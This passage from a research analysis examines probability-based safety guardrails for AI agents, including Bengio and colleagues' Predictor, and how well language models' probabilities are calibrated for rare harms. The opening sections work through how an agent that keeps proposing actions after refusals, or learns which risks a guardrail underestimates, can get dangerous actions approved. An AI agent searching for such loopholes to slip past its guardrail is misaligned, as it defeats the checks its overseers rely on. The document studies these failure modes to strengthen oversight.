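Half of the guardrail's estimates are too high, and because the overestimates can be very large, its average estimate is about 7.4 times the true probability. A developer who tested it on randomly chosen actions would see it block 99 out of 100. But an agent that keeps proposing new actions after each refusal has an even chance of getting one through within 65 attempts, and will almost certainly succeed if it tries all 1,000. If training rewards the agent for completed tasks, the agent may also learn which kinds of action have risks the guardrail tends to underestimate, and would then need far fewer attempts.

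Taking the highest estimate from three theories helps to the extent that their errors differ. If each theory has errors of the size above, the guardrail approves the following numbers of dangerous actions on average.

| Errors of the three theories | Approved, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.001 |
| Three quarters of the variance shared | about 2 |
| Identical | about 11 |

Even in the middle case, an agent that tries all 1,000 actions has about an 84% chance of finding at least one that passes.

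If the assumptions of Proposition 4.5 hold and the true theory is in the plausible set, the guardrail does not underestimate the risk of any action at any step, so the agent gains nothing by searching for an action whose risk is underestimated. This is an advantage over guarantees that hold only on average. The search becomes dangerous when the true theory is missing from the set or when a network only approximates the posterior.

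Bengio and colleagues make a weaker accuracy claim for the 2026 Predictor. They claim that with enough training, the Predictor will rarely receive questions in deployment on which it is confident but the exact posterior is uncertain. After any finite amount of training, however, such questions may still exist. An agent that searches for them makes them common among the questions the Predictor receives. Bengio and colleagues place adversarial queries outside the scope of their safety argument, though they suggest that the design should resist some of them.

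Loopholes could also arise before any agent is involved. In the seminar abstract *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, Bengio asks whether the optimisation that trains the estimated posterior could create loopholes with an optimistic bias about harm. The rule against rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers is meant to prevent an incentive for such a bias. It does not prevent errors that happen to lower the training loss, or errors that barely affect it, such as underestimates of rare harm.

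### Margins, excessive caution and partial theories

Bengio and colleagues list the conservative correction of a network's errors as an open problem. The 2026 paper proposes a safety margin. If the Predictor's answer $Q$ is never more than $\delta$ away from the exact posterior probability $P_n$, then

$$Q < c - \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P_n < c.$$

A guardrail with threshold $c$ can therefore approve an action safely, relative to $P_n$, when $Q$ is below $c - \delta$. This rule is practical when $c$ is 20%, but when $c$ is $10^{-5}$, the margin $\delta$ has to be smaller than $10^{-5}$. Even a very accurate network, always within 0.001 of the exact posterior, would not let the guardrail approve anything at that threshold. The margin also doesn't cover the gap between $P_n$ and the true probability.

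Lowering the threshold is another way to get a margin, but it also blocks more safe actions. The developer would have to lower the threshold from $10^{-5}$ to about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to reduce the expected number of dangerous approvals among the 1,000 actions from 11 to 0.01. With errors of the same size, the guardrail would then block about 79% of actions with a true risk of one in a million, even though these are ten times safer than the original limit requires. Bengio and colleagues suggest that future work train an explicit estimator of the Predictor's error, so that the threshold can be stricter where the estimates are less reliable. That estimator would need to detect the unusual cases in which the Predictor gives a wrong estimate with high confidence, which may be about as hard as avoiding the error.

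A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it also makes the guardrail more cautious, because it is more likely to include a theory that overstates the danger. Bengio and colleagues do not yet have a bound on how much this hampers the agent.

Bengio and colleagues would like to derive bounds from partial theories, so that the prior no longer has to include a single model that is right about everything. This seems the most promising of the replies, because it addresses realizability itself. People do something similar when they consider a risky decision. They tell cautious "stories" about what could go wrong, without constructing a complete model of the world.

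A story could have protected the operator with the three theories. Suppose she gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to the story that nobody can restore the backups, and thinks that a command like this one would then destroy something 10% of the time. That story alone contributes a risk of 100 in a million, ten times the threshold, and she can calculate it without a theory of the whole server. Bengio and colleagues have not yet derived bounds of this kind, and a guardrail built on such bounds would still miss any failure that its stories don't include.

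## How closely language models' probabilities match real events

The operator in the backup example guessed both figures. She could ask a language model for them instead. Researchers have studied how far such figures are from $p^*$, mostly for news events, trivia and mathematics, and less for the actions of agents.

### Three ways to read a probability from a model

Suppose a user describes a command to a model and asks whether running it will cause her to lose files. She can look up the probability the model gives to "yes" as the next token, which might be 4%. She can ask the model for a percentage, which might be 10%. Or she can ask the question 50 times and count the answers that predict a loss. If one does, the share is 2%.

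For a one-word answer, the share of samples that give that answer approaches its token probability as the number of samples grows. The two differ when the model writes whole sentences or reasons first, because many different texts can lead to the same answer. A percentage the model writes is also generated text, and it need not match either the share of samples or the token probability. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats the probability of a continuation and the percentage a model writes as separate measurements, and does not assume that either equals a posterior.

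Forecasting studies typically use the percentage a model writes, as *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) notes. The forecasting results below also use written percentages, though some systems combine several forecasts or correct them afterwards.

### Forecasts of real events

Most of these studies report the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

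The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and others from databases of figures such as share prices. Lower scores are better. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. A later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close in November 2026.

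The gap between models and superforecasters seems to have closed sooner. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, retrieves current information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

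The best systems are also not typical. *The copier line*, a forum post analysing 423,396 resolved market forecasts from ForecastBench, finds that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than copying the market price would have done.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches the web, makes forecasts and then corrects them with Platt scaling. The system matched superforecasters on 498 ForecastBench questions but trailed the market price on a harder set, which covered 322 markets at five dates each. The events had already happened, so searches could reveal the answers, and the paper estimates that about 1.65% of search results did.

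In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025 and later determine the outcomes.

| Study | Questions | Best AI system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AIA Forecaster*, ForecastBench | 498 | 0.108 | superforecasters 0.111 |
| *AIA Forecaster*, liquid markets | 1,610 | 0.126 | market price 0.111 |
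| Bosse and colleagues | 1,499 | 0.134 (Gemini 3 Pro) | GPT-5 0.149 |

Brier scores are comparable only within a row, because some sets of questions are harder than others.

In a spring 2026 tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of the best bots faced ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, they had scored −20.03. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

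These results show that the best systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions like these, but they can still be miscalibrated. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, 29% of the events happened, but the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%.

### Forecasts below 10%

A guardrail mostly has to judge small probabilities, but few studies report results for them separately. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and published the numbers behind the calibration curves. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 36 forecasts below 10%, which averaged 5.4%. If those forecasts had been well calibrated, about two of the 36 events would have happened, but seven did (19.4%).

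If those forecasts had been calibrated and the events independent, seven or more of the events would have happened only about 0.3% of the time, so the error is probably not due to chance. Its size is much less certain, because 36 cases are compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 10% to 35%. The group also mixes forecasts of 1% with forecasts of 9%, so it can't be used to judge how the model does below 5%.

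Nel's results for the other four models are doubtful. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once. If it had really predicted "yes" that often, it would have been right about 40% of the time, because only 40% of the questions resolved to "yes". Nel reports that it was right 65% of the time. GPT-5.2 probably gave its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, in which case the analysis treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". The remaining three models show a similar mismatch, while Claude's figures roughly fit its reported accuracy.

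*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) examines the 90th percentile of models' epidemic forecasts, the level that an outbreak should exceed one time in ten. The forecasts included 35 measles seasons from before the vaccine. More capable models tended to put this level higher, which improved the forecasts when an outbreak was large but made them worse in ordinary seasons, which were more common. Scoring the forecasts at a single conventional threshold did not reveal this problem. The models overestimated the risk here, so models do not always underestimate extreme events. However, this finding concerns one-in-ten events and may not apply to one-in-1,000 events.

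### Why a good Brier score says little about rare events

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.001 and a model gives it 0.00001. The hundredfold error raises the expected Brier score by

$$(0.001 - 0.00001)^2 \approx 0.000001.$$

The difference between *AIA Forecaster*'s system and the superforecasters on ForecastBench was not statistically significant, even though it was about 3,500 times larger than the penalty for underestimating a rare event a hundredfold. A model could therefore make this error on every rare event without visibly changing its ranking. On a benchmark made up entirely of such events, it would score about 0.001, which looks nearly perfect.

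Benchmark designers also have good reasons to avoid rare events. Bosse and colleagues list a "non-extreme base rate" among the qualities of a good question, because forecasts that cluster near 0% or 100% are of little use for measuring skill. They considered dropping questions with forecasts below 2% or above 98% because they seemed trivial, but kept them because there were so few.

Errors in the recorded outcomes also matter more when events are rare. A human forecaster checked 100 of the automatically determined outcomes and found one "yes" that should have been a "no". At that rate, 1,000 questions about one-in-a-thousand events would produce about ten events wrongly recorded as having happened, alongside one that did happen.

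Correcting a model's forecasts can add errors for rare events. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by the same constant, and *AIA Forecaster* uses it to push forecasts towards 0 and 1. With a constant of 1.5 and no other shift, a forecast of 30% becomes 22%, and a few hundred questions could provide enough evidence for that change. The same constant turns 1% into 0.1%, but if nearly all the data came from forecasts between 10% and 90%, there would be little evidence for that tenfold reduction.

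### Predicting what an agent's action will do

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* tests seven models on recorded sessions from two simulated environments, one with digital office workflows and one with household tasks. Each model receives the session so far, a proposed action and information about the safety rules. It then predicts whether that action, or the one at a specified later step, breaks a rule. The benchmark's label for the recorded action is the ground truth.

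The models were often accurate overall but missed many of the risky actions, which is possible because most actions are safe. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that never flags any action is 95% accurate and detects none of the risky ones. Several models detected a much smaller share of the risky actions at later steps than at the first. Giving a model the full rules could help it detect more of them.

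The study cannot measure calibration because its predictions are yes or no. Its labels record broken rules instead of damage, so a high score would show that a model can recognise forbidden actions, but not that it can estimate how often they cause losses.

The same study shows why a guardrail's success is weak evidence that its predictions are accurate. With Qwen3.5-27B as both agent and predictor, a guardrail that used predictions to block actions raised the safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. When the researchers reversed the predictions, so that the guardrail treated risky actions as safe and safe ones as risky, the safety score rose to 90.1. Task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7, which left the agent few opportunities to break rules.

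They also replaced the predictions with the results of running each action in a separate copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with the model's own predictions, because checking one action at a time did not prevent violations later in the session.

The description of an action can matter as much as what the model knows about it. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and Li, 2025) found that models often answer "yes" when asked whether a command that deletes everything on a machine is dangerous. But the same models are likely to miss such a risk in the record of a particular session, or to run such a command themselves when acting as agents. Tang and colleagues built a checker that first rewrites the session as an abstract description, in which models recognise risks more easily. The whole system reduced risky actions by 55.3%. For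 a guardrail, this means that $p_\theta$ for the same command can change with the wording of the prompt, although $p^*$ stays the same.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compares a model's written probabilities with the results of its own work, though the outcome is success rather than harm. The model chose open mathematical conjectures and estimated its chance of resolving each one. For 87 of them, the estimates averaged 61.7%, and the model resolved nine, or 10.3%.

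The estimates still contained useful information. In a random pair of one resolved and one unresolved conjecture, the resolved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time (this is the AUROC, and guessing gives 50%). With enough labelled outcomes, recalibration could turn such scores into much better probabilities, but an operator without those outcomes would have only the 61.7% figure.

### What post-training does to calibration

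Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then turn it into an assistant or agent through post-training, often using reinforcement learning that rewards answers that people prefer or that are correct.

The GPT-4 technical report is the usual historical reference for how post-training affects calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that post-training harms calibration even when it improves accuracy, and adds that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In such tests, the probability is normally the one the model assigns to a single token, the letter of the answer.

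In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead sampled 50 answers to each trivia or mathematics question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments with models of up to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and small ones did about as well as large ones.

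Many post-trained models were not well calibrated, and most of those were overconfident. In one comparison of three versions of the same model, the base model and a version trained to imitate good answers were better calibrated than one also trained on people's preferences. Reasoning before answering could also worsen calibration, even in base models. On simple mathematics problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, but its share of the sampled answers was much lower than its accuracy.

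Nakkiran and colleagues attribute base models' good calibration to their training. If a model assigns 70% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce its log loss, and training should make such an easy correction. Reinforcement learning doesn't generally reward this correction. By the same reasoning, base models may be less well calibrated on rare events, because correcting even a hundredfold error there hardly reduces the log loss.

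Measurements from 2026 show that the effect of post-training on calibration depends on what it rewards. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a small model on mathematics and tested it on difficult science questions. Rewarding only correct answers made the model more accurate but increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.218 to 0.272. A reward that also took confidence into account improved accuracy and left the gap at 0.219. *CALIBER* (2026) rewards a model for writing accurate confidence estimates both before and after it reasons, and reports calibration errors among the lowest of the methods it compares.

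*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) examines whether a model's confidence before it starts reasoning predicts which mathematics problems it will solve. After reinforcement learning, the average AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.320. A value below 0.5 means the model tended to be more confident about the problems it got wrong. Platt scaling with a positive slope preserves the order of the estimates, so it could not correct this.

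Taking probabilities from the base model may not avoid the problem. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested this with five Qwen3 models, using each base version's token probabilities to judge the post-trained version's answers. These probabilities predicted correctness less accurately than agreement among the post-trained model's repeated answers did. The good calibration of base models on trivia therefore gives little reassurance about a guardrail that uses a post-trained reasoning model.

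### Calibrated probabilities of rare harm

LawZero's Predictor is meant to give calibrated probabilities by design, but as of late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no test of its calibration. One of the three papers there tests whether language models can detect changes to their own activations. The other two give an overview of the design and discuss the risks of AI agents. LawZero writes in its plain-language account that the proposal's assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing.

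Three searches of the preprint server arXiv for papers since mid-2025 also found no study that measures how well calibrated models are on rare harms. The searches covered forecasts below 5%, calibration below 1%, and predictions of harm from agents' actions. They did not cover the wider web, the news or the medical literature, so such a study may exist elsewhere. Research on very small probabilities, such as Parulekar and Liu's, concerns how often a model produces an output.

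The size of the model error for a one-in-a-million harm is therefore unknown, and measuring it directly would take millions of labelled outcomes.
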